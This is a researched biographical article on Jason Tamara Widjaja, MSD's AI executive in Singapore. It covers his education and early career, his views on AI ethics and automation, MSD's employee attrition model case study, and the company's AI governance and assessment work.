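# Jason Tamara Widjaja, AI executive at MSD in Singapore

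## Education and the path into data science, to 2016

Jason Tamara Widjaja is executive director of artificial intelligence (AI) at the drug company MSD and works from its technology centre in Singapore. MSD is the name that the US company Merck & Co. uses outside the United States and Canada. According to his profile on the website of the technology conference Asia Tech x Singapore, which misprints his first name as "James", he leads the company's global work on AI science and AI governance and reports to its Chief AI Officer. AI governance is the set of rules, roles and checks that determine how an organisation's staff may build and use AI.

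Three Singapore bodies recur in his work outside the company. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) is the government body that leads the country's work on AI governance. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) administers its data protection law and, with IMDA, published the Model AI Governance Framework, voluntary guidance for organisations that use AI. The two agencies are close. For example, the speaker list of KDD (2021), a data science conference, lists Yeong Zee Kin as both an assistant chief executive of IMDA and a deputy commissioner of PDPC. The Singapore Computer Society (SCS) is a professional body for people who work in computing.

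Most public information about Widjaja's life before MSD comes from Widjaja himself, in interviews and in conference biographies, which speakers usually supply. The biographies agree, but they repeat whole sentences from year to year, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate. A few documents by other people help verify his Melbourne years but almost nothing earlier.

### Degrees and their dates

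Widjaja took a computing degree at the National University of Singapore, then first-class honours in business information systems and human resources management at Middlesex University. He then earned a Master of Business Administration (MBA) and a master's in business analytics, both from Melbourne Business School. SingHealth Academy, a healthcare training body in Singapore, dated the MBA to 2010 and the analytics degree to 2015 in a biography for a 2019 talk, and Singapore Technology Week gave the same dates in 2023. Both imply that he finished the MBA in 2010, but they state only that he made the school's Dean's List, an honour for high marks, that year.

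The two earlier degrees have no published dates, but his remarks give a rough idea. In *Data Science Tips for Startups to Large Companies* (2018), a Super Data Science Podcast interview with the host Kirill Eremenko, he said he had taken his qualifications at five-year intervals. Counting back from 2010 puts the honours degree at about 2005 and the computing degree at about 2000. That fits what he told Alex Antic in an interview for *Creators of Intelligence* (Packt, 2023), that his first degree was "maybe 20 or so years ago". Both remarks are loose, so the dates could easily be off by a year or two.

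The full title of his honours degree covers both human resources and information systems, but he has shortened it in different ways. He told Eremenko it was in human resources, while his Udemy instructor page, *Data Science Team Leader, Ex-Consultant, Quiet Introvert*, lists it as information systems. In *Jason Tamara Widjaja and the AI People*, Antic thought the human resources half gave Widjaja an unusual perspective for someone leading technical teams.

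The one real disagreement over dates is when Widjaja graduated from Melbourne Business School's analytics course. His biographies give 2015, but the school's *Why combining analytics with an MBA worked for Jason Widjaja*, an alumni profile that also advertises new part-time versions of the course, gives 2016. He probably finished the one-year course in 2015, the year the school introduced it, and collected the degree in 2016. According to Datanami's *Yellowfin Teams With Melbourne Business School*, a company announcement dated 24 July, Widjaja and David Loong were in the team of four that won a $2,000 prize in the course's data warehousing module. The same name appears in the school's *Celebrating our inaugural MBusA graduates*, where Loong shares the prize for best academic performance in the first class, which had 32 students and held its graduation ceremony on 30 January. The shared team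 strongly suggests that Widjaja belonged to that class, in which case both dates are right.

For the prize, students built sales reports for managers at Carlton Group Pharmacy, which had supplied the brief. The reports had to cover the most important customers and the most profitable products, store locations and periods, and students built them with software from the Melbourne company Yellowfin. Widjaja told Datanami that the win was encouraging because the team had applied classroom skills to something close to a real commercial project. The course drew on computer science, statistics, mathematics and business management, and included a five-week industry placement.

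The school has confirmed the Melbourne degrees, and an announcement from the time also supports the second. The Singapore and Middlesex degrees are known only from his own account, which nothing contradicts.

### Early jobs and consulting in Melbourne

His time in the police is the least documented part of his career. In *Getting started in data science*, the first part of their interview, Antic asked him about "the interesting role you had early on as a police inspector". Neither the question nor any other source gives dates or names the force, and his conference biographies omit the post.

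The police post is also hard to fit into the rest of the chronology. In BusinessBecause's *Why MBA* (2014), an interview for a website about business schools, Widjaja said his first full-time job was as a management trainee, moving between different areas of a business he did not name. He said he decided on an MBA "about two years after I started full-time work, in mid-2008". Mid-2008 could be when he made the decision or when he started work. Only the first reading leaves enough time for an MBA with honours in 2010, so he probably started work around 2006. In that case, he held the police post either before what he counts as the start of his full-time career or in the short gap between the traineeship and Melbourne.

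Rotating through the business had persuaded him that his qualifications and career were not well aligned. He chose Melbourne for the city, the mix of international students, the teaching staff and Australian working culture, which he called a welcome contrast with the management he had experienced in Singapore. About half of the MBA was electives, and he chose ones in strategy and quantitative skills because he hoped to manage a "quants team" of numerical analysts one day.

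His only named employer in Australia is Litmus Group, a management consultancy that PwC later bought. He told BusinessBecause that while looking for work he had met more than fifteen of the school's alumni one to one, to understand how the local consulting business worked and where he might fit. In April 2014 he was a senior consultant at Litmus; Melbourne Business School gives his title as managing consultant, presumably after a later promotion. Neither source gives the dates he joined or left. He worked on strategy, cost reduction, operations, investments and analytics for clients' customer, asset management, human resources and IT departments, among others. He had chosen a small firm for this breadth, and said that unlike some of his peers he was in no hurry to specialise.

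### How he came to data science

When Eremenko asked how he had entered data science, the use of statistics and software to make predictions and decisions from data, Widjaja said he "kind of stumbled into it". He described his background as undirected. He told the Super Data Science Podcast that recruiters saw a middle-aged man on his fourth qualification and wanted him to make up his mind.

Widjaja recalled that around 2013 or 2014 employers began to describe the ideal data scientist with a Venn diagram of business, statistics and computing. Someone with all three skills was called a "unicorn", so rare that the usual advice was to assemble a team instead. Widjaja noticed that his own degrees covered all three. Within a short time he had gone from a candidate who could not settle to one whom employers wanted, though what he had studied had not changed. He also said that this happened towards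 the end of his last degree, which began in 2015. If so, the dates he gave are slightly early. That degree also mattered more than he suggested, because his studies in computing and human resources and his MBA covered business and computing, but his statistics training came largely from the analytics course.

Widjaja's earlier interview suggests that his move into data science was less accidental than the word "stumbled" implies. In April 2014, before he had a data science job, he told BusinessBecause that he had shaped his MBA towards running a quantitative team. He later gave Melbourne Business School an account that makes the move sound more deliberate. At work he had become the "default quantitative person". He saw analytics teams reporting to project managers, finance teams and commercial teams, with nobody above them who understood data, and concluded that companies would need managers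 who did. He then compared courses in Britain, the United States and across the Asia-Pacific region, and found surprisingly few that combined technical depth with business use. That profile is partly an advertisement for the course, and people tend to remember their choices as more purposeful than they were. But the 2014 interview, given without hindsight about data science, also suggests a deliberate choice. He had probably been heading for some mixture of business and numbers for years before it had a name and was in demand.

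He has described not fitting a category at other times too. He told Antic that when he took his first degree in Singapore, people labelled students as computing, business or arts people. He knew he did not want a purely technical job, and struggled to find work that combined his interests. In Melbourne, fellow professionals told him that someone who already had a master's degree should be doing a PhD, not another master's. He replied that they were wrong to sort people into business or analytics, because large companies were all trying to base decisions on data and their senior leaders needed to understand it.

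The Venn diagram had improved Widjaja's prospects, but he told Eremenko that it was incomplete. He gave the example of MSD, which employs a large group of scientists. Many of them have no degree in statistics or computing, so an employer who screened for those degrees would miss them. They are nonetheless very good at data science because they apply the scientific method, starting with a hypothesis and a way to test it, while others start with a set of data.

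Eremenko partly defended the diagram as a general filter for recruiters and a way to show how much the field involves, provided that nobody treats it as the only test. The two positions are compatible, because Widjaja's complaint is about credentials. A laboratory scientist may well have learned a good deal of statistics without a degree in it, so the three circles could describe what the work requires and still be a poor guide to who can do it. Widjaja relies on his own impression of colleagues and gives no figures on how such scientists perform. His point is still plausible, and the definition he was criticising had favoured him.

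### A mentor, other people's start-ups and his own

Widjaja spent about seven years in Australia, mostly in Melbourne. Around 2013, while still a consultant, he looked for advice on data science and kept finding Eugene Dubossarsky's name in the online communities of both Sydney and Melbourne. By Widjaja's account, Dubossarsky had founded data science groups in the two cities. Widjaja assumed he was in Sydney and wrote to him unprompted, suggesting they meet if he ever came to Melbourne. Dubossarsky happened to be there that afternoon, so they met within hours, and they kept meeting afterwards. Widjaja told the Super Data Science Podcast that he regarded Dubossarsky as "a mentor of sorts" who had helped him a great deal as he entered the field. His search for advice is another sign that he did not come to data science entirely by chance.

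He also judged business-plan competitions. Through these and other contact with young companies, he estimated that he had looked at a few hundred, mostly in technology. Companies selling to consumers outnumbered those selling to businesses by at least four or five to one, both in Australia and later in Singapore. He was not sure why but guessed that few young founders had worked long enough to know what a business would buy. He thought an AI company had better prospects selling to businesses, because it would face fewer competitors and large firms were beginning to set money aside for experiments.

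Judging led him to attempt one or two start-ups of his own in Australia, where, in his words, he "failed miserably". He did not tell Eremenko their names or dates, and no other source identifies them. They are separate from Lauretta.io, the AI company that, according to his biographies, came after his return to Singapore.

By his account, the problems began with outsourcing to save money. He was somewhat technical at the time but could not write a whole program alone, so he hired an overseas provider to develop it. He had to explain remotely what he wanted, in long emails and documents of five to ten pages listing features and requirements. He came to think most of that effort was wasted. "Words are a terrible medium to convey technology requirements," he said. A rough sketch of the screens or a simple prototype would have taken less time and conveyed more. He has since advised founders to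 keep their developers in house.

The broader mistake, which he said he saw most often in experienced professionals, was to run a start-up like a department of a large company. Such founders write plans and documentation and settle their value proposition before showing customers anything. He recommended Eric Ries's *The Lean Startup*, which urges founders to test unfinished products early, and said that doing so required a thick skin. He observed that a small company has the same organisation chart as a large one, except that the founder's name is in every role. He therefore thought a co-founder with different skills was crucial, and admitted that working with someone very unlike himself was the hardest part for him.

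All of this is one founder's diagnosis of his own failures, made several years later, and there is no way to tell whether in-house developers would have saved either company. The point about documents is better supported than the general advice around it because it describes a specific failure he watched happen.

He moved back to Singapore in 2016. He told Eremenko he did so partly because the government was trying to make the country a centre for AI in Southeast Asia. Two years after the move, he still thought it was too early to say how well that would work.

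## First years at MSD and early views on AI ethics, 2016 to 2018

Widjaja joined MSD in Singapore straight after his analytics course. In April 2018 he said he had been there "just for over two years", which puts his start in early 2016. The company had opened his workplace in 2015 as a US$8 million Global IT Innovation Hub, which later became the Singapore Tech Center, according to *Merck Sharp & Dohme (MSD)*, a profile by Singapore's Economic Development Board. Widjaja described it as one of three regional hubs, with the others in the United States and Europe, and said it had about 300 technology staff.

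Nearly all the detail about his first two years at MSD comes from his interview with Kirill Eremenko on the Super Data Science Podcast. He started as a senior data scientist and became an associate director. Eremenko, going by Widjaja's LinkedIn profile, said this had taken six months and asked how he did it. Widjaja did not dispute the figure, but called the period "more of an extended probation period", in which he had to learn a new industry and manage a larger team than he was used to. That suggests MSD may have had him in mind for the senior post from the start, which would make the promotion a smaller step than it appears.

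By April 2018 he led about 12 data scientists and expected to have around 15 by the middle of the year. He said managing them took up most of his life. He wanted them to work on prototypes and models, and to leave data management, routine reporting and most software engineering to the hub's IT specialists, who could do it better. He also thought the specialists were important because a model that works on one person's laptop needs much more work before a company can rely on it every day.

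The rest of his job was to make data science workable in a large company. Large companies plan early and want a business case before they spend money, but data scientists often cannot say whether an idea will work until they have tried it and seen whether the data are good enough. Colleagues also knew how to ask for a mobile app but not for a model, so their requests could be vague. His team therefore worked more like internal consultants than a service desk, joining projects early and narrowing each request to something "possible, feasible, and valuable".

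### When software may decide alone

The region had two data science teams. One did what Widjaja called decision science, analysing data to help people make business decisions. His own team built AI and data products, though he was still deciding what to call it. He said the two differed in who makes the decision.

He explained this with a common classification of analytics. Descriptive analytics covers what happened, predictive what will happen, and prescriptive what to do about it. Widjaja criticized this scheme for assuming that a person will make the decision. If software can already recommend the best action, it could sometimes take it. He would allow this when the software can identify the best action, a bad decision would do almost no harm, and "pretty good is good enough". Read strictly, the first condition makes the last unnecessary, so he presumably meant that the software should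 usually be right and that a slightly worse choice should not matter.

Printer paper is a simple example, though not one of Widjaja's. Suppose an office uses five packs a week and deliveries take two weeks. Software that reorders when stock falls to twelve packs has the figures it needs, and two packs will normally be left when the delivery arrives. If it orders too early, some paper sits in a cupboard, and if it orders too late, someone borrows a pack from another floor. The timing doesn't have to be perfect, so a manager who approved every order would be wasting time. Now suppose a hospital ward uses the same software to order insulin. The arithmetic is the same and the software may be just as accurate, but running out could kill a patient. The second condition therefore fails, and a pharmacist should check the orders.

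As the example shows, his test depends on more than accuracy. Somebody also has to estimate how serious a mistake would be, which is difficult when the software makes millions of small decisions.

### Three kinds of domain knowledge

Widjaja had never studied pharmaceuticals, a gap he said "stares me in the face every day". Eremenko asked Widjaja how he had succeeded in an industry he knew nothing about. He replied that "domain knowledge" covers more than industry knowledge, and divided it into three kinds.

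For him, industry knowledge would mean subjects such as drug discovery and genomics. Functional knowledge covers a department's work, such as sales, finance or human resources, which is similar in a drug company and a mining company. The third kind is a data science speciality, such as natural language processing (the analysis of text and speech) or computer vision (the analysis of images). A language specialist can work for human resources one year and marketing the next. He thought this kind became relevant when the hiring manager was not a data scientist.

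Widjaja lacked the first kind but had a good deal of the second, so he thought the move was "not that bad a jump". His studies in human resources and his years as a consultant support this view. Eremenko guessed that 80 or 90 per cent of a person's skills would carry over. Neither man had data on this, and the share surely depends on the job, since someone who forecasts sales can change industries more easily than someone who models how proteins behave.

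Widjaja was still studying the industry in 2018, including at least the basics of bioinformatics, which applies computing to biological data. He said he did this partly to avoid wasting his colleagues' time. He argued that degrees and departments train people in separate specialties, while a business problem usually involves several departments.

### Lauretta.io and advice to start-ups

Outside MSD, his main connection with start-ups was Lauretta.io, a Singapore company that analyses video from security cameras. His 2019 biography for SingHealth Academy describes him as its co-founder with his brother Galvin. The biography in IMDA's *Technical Sharing Session on AI Safety Practices*, for an August 2024 event, repeats the claim in the same words.

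He described things differently in 2018. While praising Singapore's support for AI companies, he said that "my younger brother runs an AI startup" and that his brother had chosen Singapore partly because of that support. He did not name the company or claim any part in it, although he had just spent much of the interview discussing start-ups, including his own failures. Galvin's account also leaves Jason out. Incongruent's *S5E1 What Your Movement Reveals*, a podcast interview, introduces Galvin as founder and chief executive, and he traces the idea to three restaurants he ran in Singapore for their father.

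However, Galvin calls himself "cofounder of Lauretta" in a forum post on Product Hunt (*Galvin Widjaja*), which implies at least one other founder. A chief executive also "runs" a company whether or not he founded it alone. The most likely explanation is that Jason helped found Lauretta while working full time at MSD, and that Galvin has run it. Jason's contribution is unknown.

Gust's *Lauretta.io*, an early profile on a site for start-ups seeking investors, dates the company's founding to September 2016 and lists a staff of five. At the time, Lauretta used shopping malls' existing cameras to manage cleaning and other upkeep, and tracked shoppers' gaze to estimate what they wanted to buy. The company put the labour saving at 15 per cent, or $110,000 a year. It later moved towards security. Techstars' *Lauretta.io*, a profile from the start-up accelerator whose programme Lauretta completed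 in 2020, lists airports, prisons and air bases among the places where customers use its software.

Galvin told Incongruent that the software matches a person's whole appearance, including clothes and way of walking, from one camera to the next to reconstruct their route through a building. It then adds where the person looked, where they paused and who was with them, and infers what they came to do. Shops want to know how keen a customer is, and security teams want to find people whose behaviour doesn't fit the place. He claimed 95 to 98 per cent accuracy across a quarter of a million people in a mall, but he is the only source for that figure.

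The best outside evidence is a $199,950 contract that the US Department of Homeland Security awarded Lauretta to adapt its software for airport checkpoints where passengers screen themselves (DHS, 2021). The software would give each passenger a temporary identifier that expires when they leave the checkpoint, and would not use facial recognition. Galvin says he avoids facial recognition because he once copied the encoding of his own face from a cheap door camera to his computer, which recognised him immediately, and he concluded that a thief could do the same. But a person's walk can also identify them, so how anonymous the system is depends on what it stores and for how long.

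Both biographies also say that Widjaja mentored AI start-ups with local venture capital firms, but they name neither the firms nor the start-ups. The podcast gives some idea of his advice. He saw that new methods took years to get from academic conferences into the products that large companies buy, and that researchers often published their code. A small company could take advantage of that delay, and his own team at MSD adapted code that Facebook and Google had released. He also told founders that selling to a small industry has an advantage, because when one company sees a competitor using AI, its managers ask, "Who did that for you?" He was less impressed by the AI label, since almost every start-up he saw mentioned AI or machine learning and many had neither by a strict definition.

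### His case for AI ethics

Widjaja told Eremenko that the business case for AI was very good, but that AI could easily cause harm simply by being efficient. His first concern was discrimination. A machine learning model applies patterns from past data to new cases, so if employers have favoured men, a model that learns from their decisions will tend to favour men too, wherever a company installs it. Unless someone corrects the data or the model, he said, the company is choosing to "systematize whatever exists today" and speed it up.

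His example was research from Carnegie Mellon University that, by his summary, showed that men saw an advertisement for a high-paying job more often than women did. This matches a 2015 study by Datta and colleagues, which *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, cites alongside later work with similar results. Widjaja supposed that a model somewhere in the system was giving people points for their gender. The later studies suggest that the cause can be less direct. One found that fewer women than men saw advertisements for science and technology careers even though the advertiser had not targeted either sex. Another traced such gaps to the platform's own optimisation. An employer that takes care to avoid bias could therefore still reach mostly men.

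The example also shows a weakness in his test for automation. Software that places job advertisements seems to pass, because showing one person the wrong advertisement does almost no harm and a pretty good choice is good enough. The harm appears only across thousands of people, when women as a group hear about fewer good jobs. The test works better if "cost" includes the combined harm from all the software's decisions, including harm to people outside the company.

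AI could already do many routine office tasks, and Widjaja expected it to take on more. He thought most of the gains would probably go to people who were already among the richest. He accepted that AI would create jobs as well as remove them, but doubted that people who lost their jobs could move into the new ones. He offered no figures for either claim.

His last concern was the conflict between privacy and security. He had recently visited China for the first time, which sharpened the contrast for him between using all data in the name of security and hiding all data in the name of privacy. Every use of AI falls somewhere between the two, and he wondered whether one organisation's restraint matters if another ignores the rules. Lauretta, which follows people through buildings but leaves out their faces, is one attempt at a middle position.

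He concluded that ethics should keep pace with business and technology. The projects he saw had business staff and technical staff, but hardly anyone responsible for ethics. Such a person could test a model for bias or question why it needed certain data. They could do very little about who gets rich from AI or whether displaced workers find new jobs, so his remedy addresses only some of the concerns he listed.

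### Who should pay for it

Eremenko objected that companies act because regulation compels them or because they expect a profit, and that they probably had neither reason to set up an ethics team. He asked Widjaja to imagine five identical companies. If one sets up an ethics team, its costs rise and its profit falls.

Widjaja conceded much of this. He called it a tragedy of the commons, in which somebody ought to do the work but nobody is penalised for leaving it to others. He was not sure companies were best placed to do it, and suggested governments, think tanks and non-profits. But he did not think companies should wait for the "heavy hammer of regulations". He preferred light self-regulation to a dozen new audit requirements for a single AI project.

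This gives companies a collective reason to act, but it does not answer Eremenko's point, because a company benefits from avoiding heavy regulation whether or not it helped. As an invented example, suppose each of the five companies earns 100, an ethics team costs 5, and heavy regulation would cost each company 20. If all five govern themselves and the government is satisfied, each earns 95, compared with 80 under regulation. But a company that leaves the work to the other four earns 100, provided that four are enough. If the other four do nothing, a company that acts alone pays for both the team and the regulation, so it earns 75 instead of the 80 it would earn without the team.

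Eremenko took Widjaja to mean that a company should prepare for regulation before it arrives, which is a stronger argument. Readiness mainly benefits the company that pays for it. If early work halves the later cost of regulation to 10, the company that acts alone earns 85 instead of 80. With these figures, the team is worth its cost if the chance of regulation is above one half. Widjaja replied that the law would always lag practice by some years. This weakens the financial case, since the company must pay for the team while it waits, but it also means that nobody else will be preventing harm in the meantime.

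Later evidence from job advertising gives little support to relying on self-governance. Dotto (2025), in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, reported a Dutch decision that Facebook's algorithm had shown "typically female professions" mainly to women, and that its owner, Meta, should have monitored and corrected it. Outside pressure has not reliably solved the problem either. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) cites an audit that still found demographic bias in Meta's tools for choosing audiences, despite changes required by a 2019 legal settlement. This is one company's record, but it suggests that Widjaja was right to want ethics work inside companies and too hopeful that they would do enough of it unprompted. His team at MSD later included an AI ethics and governance group, according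 to Big Data World Asia's biography, *Jason Tamara Widjaja*.

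## AI governance inside MSD, 2019 to 2026

By 2019 AI governance had become part of Widjaja's job. According to his biography for a talk that year, SingHealth Academy's *Responsible AI in Practice*, he led a data science team in MSD's Global Data Science Competency whose specialities included AI governance and ethics. In a 2022 interview, Computer Weekly's *How MSD is harnessing AI*, he said the company had started an AI ethics and governance function about three years earlier. TechTarget's list of Aaron Tan's articles dates the interview to 28 June.

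His title in the interview was director for AI and head of responsible AI. He ran a large data science team in Singapore and was responsible for getting business results from AI across the company. Some of his staff built AI products for internal use or assessed software from suppliers, and others piloted new applications. They worked flexible hours because the team had members around the world.

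Widjaja was still a director when he spoke at Big Data World Asia in October 2023, and IMDA listed him as executive director for its event on 27 August 2024. He was probably promoted between the two events, although conference biographies can be out of date. By October 2025, he led both AI science and AI governance and set guidelines for how the company designs its AI systems, according to *Jason Widjaja*, his biography for the GovWare security conference.

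In the latest profile, from Asia Tech x Singapore, Widjaja reports to the Chief AI Officer. The profile is undated, but the organiser's website now advertises its May 2027 event, and there is no sign that he had changed jobs by December 2026. MSD's *Gaurav Gupta* (2026), a September profile of its chief information and digital officer, states that Gupta leads the company's global AI strategy and sits on its executive team. The Chief AI Officer presumably works under Gupta, which would put Widjaja two levels below that team.

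### The attrition model

The best-documented example of AI governance at MSD involves an attrition model, which estimates how likely each employee is to leave. MSD's Singapore hub used the model to study engagement and attrition in one of the company's offices. It is a case study in PDPC's *Compendium of Use Cases*, which shows how organisations apply the Model AI Governance Framework. Widjaja dates the compendium to 2020.

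PDPC does not name Widjaja. He told Computer Weekly that MSD was proud of the case study, and the magazine listed employee retention among his team's subjects in 2022. He may well have overseen the project, but no source credits him with the model or its safeguards.

Under the framework, organisations should decide how much human involvement a system needs based on the probability and severity of harm. An online shop can let software recommend food without supervision, because customers can ignore a bad suggestion. A driver supervises satellite navigation and can take over. For the attrition model, MSD chose a human-in-the-loop arrangement, in which the model could flag the employees most likely to leave but managers and human resources (HR) staff made the decisions. MSD did this because acting on a wrong prediction could lead to unfair treatment, for example over benefits. Widjaja's 2018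 test for automation would also leave these decisions to people, since he would let software decide alone only where a mistake did almost no harm.

The project team excluded demographic data such as gender and ethnicity from the model to reduce bias. The team had to learn what each of the model's inputs meant and where it came from, and a data specialist from the business unit explained how colleagues had altered the data. The team also had to decide how many years of data to use. More years provide more examples of people leaving, but departures before a change of senior leadership may be a poor guide to later ones.

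Only selected leaders could see the results and the list of employees at highest risk. MSD trained the unit's executive leader and the HR staff who worked with the unit to interpret the scores. Its user experience designers passed employees' concerns to HR and management. MSD also created the post of Data Scientist (AI Ethics and Data Privacy). The person in this post weighed the benefits of AI systems against ethical concerns and oversaw the use of explanation techniques in sensitive projects. Widjaja had complained in 2018 that hardly anyone on the projects he saw was responsible for ethics.

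### Two employees with the same score

To explain the model's predictions, MSD's team ranked the features by their overall importance in explaining attrition, so that managers could see which were generally associated with employees leaving. The team also showed which features had raised or lowered each employee's score.

PDPC illustrates this with two employees who both score 0.66 for different reasons. The features in its example are samples, not the ones MSD's model selected. In the sample, a tenure of two to three years, a neutral performance rating and the length of time in a position are linked to leaving. A good rating, a tenure of 10 to 15 years and a promotion within two years are linked to staying.

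The breakdown is useful because two employees can have the same score for different reasons. In an invented example, the average score is 0.30. One employee has been at the company for two years, which adds 0.26, and has a neutral rating, which adds 0.10, for a total of 0.66. Another has spent eight years in the same position, which adds 0.40, and has a neutral rating, which adds 0.06 in her case, but her twelve years at the company subtract 0.10, so her total is also 0.66. A manager who saw only the scores would treat the two alike. With the breakdown, the manager might find the newcomer a mentor and offer the other employee a different job.

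An explanation of this sort accounts for the score, not the employee's reasons for leaving. Someone who has stayed in one position for years may be leaving because their manager never promotes anyone, in which case a new job under the same manager would not help. The breakdown is a good reason to talk to the employee, but it does not replace that conversation.

MSD also compared the model's predictions with those of the division's business leaders and treated disagreements as a reason for discussion. This seems sensible, particularly if the leaders made their predictions before seeing the scores, though PDPC does not say whether they did.

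### What the case study leaves unmeasured

PDPC describes MSD's process in some detail but gives no results, such as accuracy, error rates for different groups or effect on retention. By contrast, its chapter on Ngee Ann Polytechnic, a Singapore college that used AI to shortlist applicants, reports an accuracy of 76 per cent.

Accuracy alone would have been a poor measure of MSD's model. If 10 employees in 100 leave each year, a model that predicts nobody will leave is 90 per cent accurate but useless. The share of flagged employees who left, and the share of leavers the model had flagged, would be more informative. A score of 0.66 means a two-in-three chance of leaving only if about two-thirds of the people with that score do leave, which also needs checking.

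The effect on retention is harder to measure, because managers act on the predictions. If a flagged employee gets a promotion and stays, either the promotion worked or the model was wrong about her. To tell which, MSD would need to compare her with similar employees whose managers had not seen a score. Widjaja told Computer Weekly that the work had led to changes that improved employees' experience and was ultimately meant to improve retention, but he gave no figures.

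Excluding gender and ethnicity is the weakest of the safeguards. It prevents the model from using them directly, but other features can stand in for them. Suppose an office has 100 women and 100 men, and 20 of each will leave. A model with no information about gender flags everyone who has gone two years without a promotion, which is 60 women and 40 men, including all 40 people who will leave. It wrongly flags 40 of the 80 women who will stay but only 20 of the 80 men, so its error rate among those who stay is twice as high for women, even though gender was excluded.

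*Applied and Filtered* describes a real case of a similar problem, in which fewer women than men saw untargeted job advertisements. The parallel is loose because an advertising platform may know its users' sex, while MSD's team withheld that information from its model. But in both cases, deciding not to use gender does not guarantee an equal result.

Somebody has to know the employees' gender to find such a gap, even though the model is not given it. *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), published by AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, describes a later example from Singapore, where a tool that screens job candidates was tested. The tests measured the tool's impact ratio by sex, by race and by the two combined. An impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. In the invented office it would be 40 divided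 by 60, or about 0.67, which would at least prompt someone to ask why.

Such a gap harms different groups depending on how managers use the list. Employees the model misses lose out if managers offer flagged employees more pay or better work, while those it wrongly flags lose out if managers quietly stop investing in anyone who seems likely to leave. MSD said its leaders would use the results to promote employee satisfaction, which suggests the first use. Restricting access protects employees from gossip, but the people with access also have the most power over employees' careers.

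The human-in-the-loop rule prevents automatic action, but a manager who reviews a skewed list one name at a time may never notice the skew. Explanations for each person could expose a suspicious feature if someone asked whether it was standing in for gender. The ethics and privacy specialist would have been the obvious person to ask that question and to compare error rates between groups, but PDPC mentions no such comparison. It also doesn't mention telling employees that a model was scoring them, whereas Ngee Ann notified its applicants and sent them a video about its system.

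The case study is short, and PDPC published it to encourage other companies, so MSD may have done more than it describes. It is good evidence that MSD thought carefully about how to use a sensitive model, but very weak evidence that the model was accurate or fair.

### What counts as AI

A company has to decide which of its systems count as AI before it can assess them. Widjaja told Computer Weekly that people used the term so loosely that he had heard someone blame "the AI system" for a slow lift. He did not want every spreadsheet macro, or every software robot that copies data between programs, to trigger an AI assessment.

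His team therefore asked what method a system used, which could range from simple arithmetic to deep learning, the layered neural networks behind most modern AI. It also asked whether the system learned from data and, "crucially", whether it made automated decisions. He did not explain how the answers combine. They can't all be requirements for oversight, because the attrition model, which learned from data but left every decision to a person, plainly needed it. Conversely, a fixed rule that automatically rejects job applicants with a gap in their employment learns nothing and uses trivial arithmetic, yet it could do more harm than many deep learning systems. The questions work best as warning signs, any of which could justify a closer look.

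The MSD working group that looked more closely had representatives from medical affairs, legal, policy, AI, cyber security, and ethics and compliance. Widjaja said the group was mixed because people who know policy may not understand how AI works, and vice versa. He added that views of what is ethical vary between regions, which matters to a company that sells medicines in many countries.

The AI ethicist role was meant to address the same problem within one job. Widjaja said it required a technical understanding of AI and a working knowledge of policy and risk management, and that its purpose was to ensure staff followed ethical governance frameworks when developing and introducing AI. He called the role new in 2022, although PDPC had already described a similar specialist post. The AI ethicist role may have been the same job under a simpler name.

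Widjaja also said that companies should think of AI as "socio-technical systems", as much about people and communities as about data and code. For example, the same attrition model could leave employees better off in one office and worse off in another, depending on how managers used its list. Testing the code alone would not reveal the difference. He concluded that developers should involve the people a system affects. By that standard the working group was incomplete, since the departments he listed did not include HR, and he mentioned no patients or employees as members. MSD's user experience designers had partly filled this gap by gathering employees' concerns for the attrition project.

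He applied similar reasoning to medical data. MSD was looking for partners to investigate federated learning, which trains a model on data held in several places without the owners having to share it. Several hospitals could, for instance, help train one model while each kept its own patient records. This would avoid some of the difficulty of moving health data but not settle who may use it or for what. Widjaja wanted governments, scientists and the healthcare sector to agree on a framework for sharing health data ethically.

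### Assessing every system in production

Widjaja's recent biographies describe a larger governance role than the one he had in 2022. IMDA's biography from August 2024 lists him as a co-author of MSD's AI policy and the leader of its AI risk and trust and safety teams. The latest profile from Asia Tech x Singapore adds that he co-wrote MSD's mandatory AI training courses and that his teams are responsible for assessing "every AI system in production", meaning those in use. The teams are also building the company's abilities in AI assurance, stewardship, and trust and safety. Assurance usually means producing evidence that a system works as intended, and trust and safety usually means preventing misuse and harm. Stewardship is vaguer and probably means looking after systems once they are in use.

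The policy and the courses appear to be internal. In May 2023 MSD issued a two-page public statement of principles (MSD, 2023), in which it promises to assess its AI systems for safety, test their accuracy, monitor them continuously and retrain them as necessary. MSD also promises an "appropriate level" of human oversight but does not specify who decides what is appropriate. The statement refers to internal AI policies without quoting them. It names no authors, so it is unknown whether Widjaja contributed to it.

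Two job advertisements for the Singapore ethics and governance team, both with a closing date of 31 July 2026, give more detail about the assessments. The post of *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Ethics and Governance Specialist*, for someone with up to two years' experience, involves finding risks in AI projects and recommending ways to reduce them. The projects range from clinical research and animal health to supply chains. The specialist also helps test models, agents and whole systems for performance, safety, security and explainability. Agents are AI programs that carry out tasks in several steps with some independence.

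The more senior post, which MSD advertised as *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Ethics and Governance Senior Specialist*, requires at least four years' experience and includes leading the AI risk assessment team. Its holder audits data and models for bias and fairness, the kind of check missing from the attrition case study. The advertisements support Widjaja's account of what his teams do, but they only describe duties, so they are not evidence that MSD's systems are fair.

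Other senior staff share this work. Aravind Sesagiri Raamkumar leads research in Singapore on evaluating the company's models and agents and making them safe, according to Asia Tech x Singapore's *Dr. Aravind Sesagiri Raamkumar*. Pavel Vacha is listed as director for responsible AI and AI research in the summary of his undated talk, *AI Transformation in Pharma*. Vacha promised his audience a way to decide when an autonomous agent is worth using and when traditional AI would be safer and cheaper. Widjaja asked an earlier version of this question in 2018, about when software may decide alone. Whether either man reports to Widjaja is not public.

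MSD has also let outsiders test at least one system. In a 2025 pilot organised by IMDA and its AI Verify Foundation, the testing firm Resaro examined iRAP, a tool that helps MSD's staff write clinical study reports, which are formal accounts of a drug trial's methods and results. The foundation's *MSD X Resaro* (2025) explains that iRAP combines a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, with fixed rules. Restrictions on synthetic data and software access limited Resaro's ability to test the language model separately. Separate testing would help show whether a wrong figure in a draft came from the language model or the rules, which need different fixes. The data also lacked variety, and reviewers needed to know clinical terms and the logic of trials.

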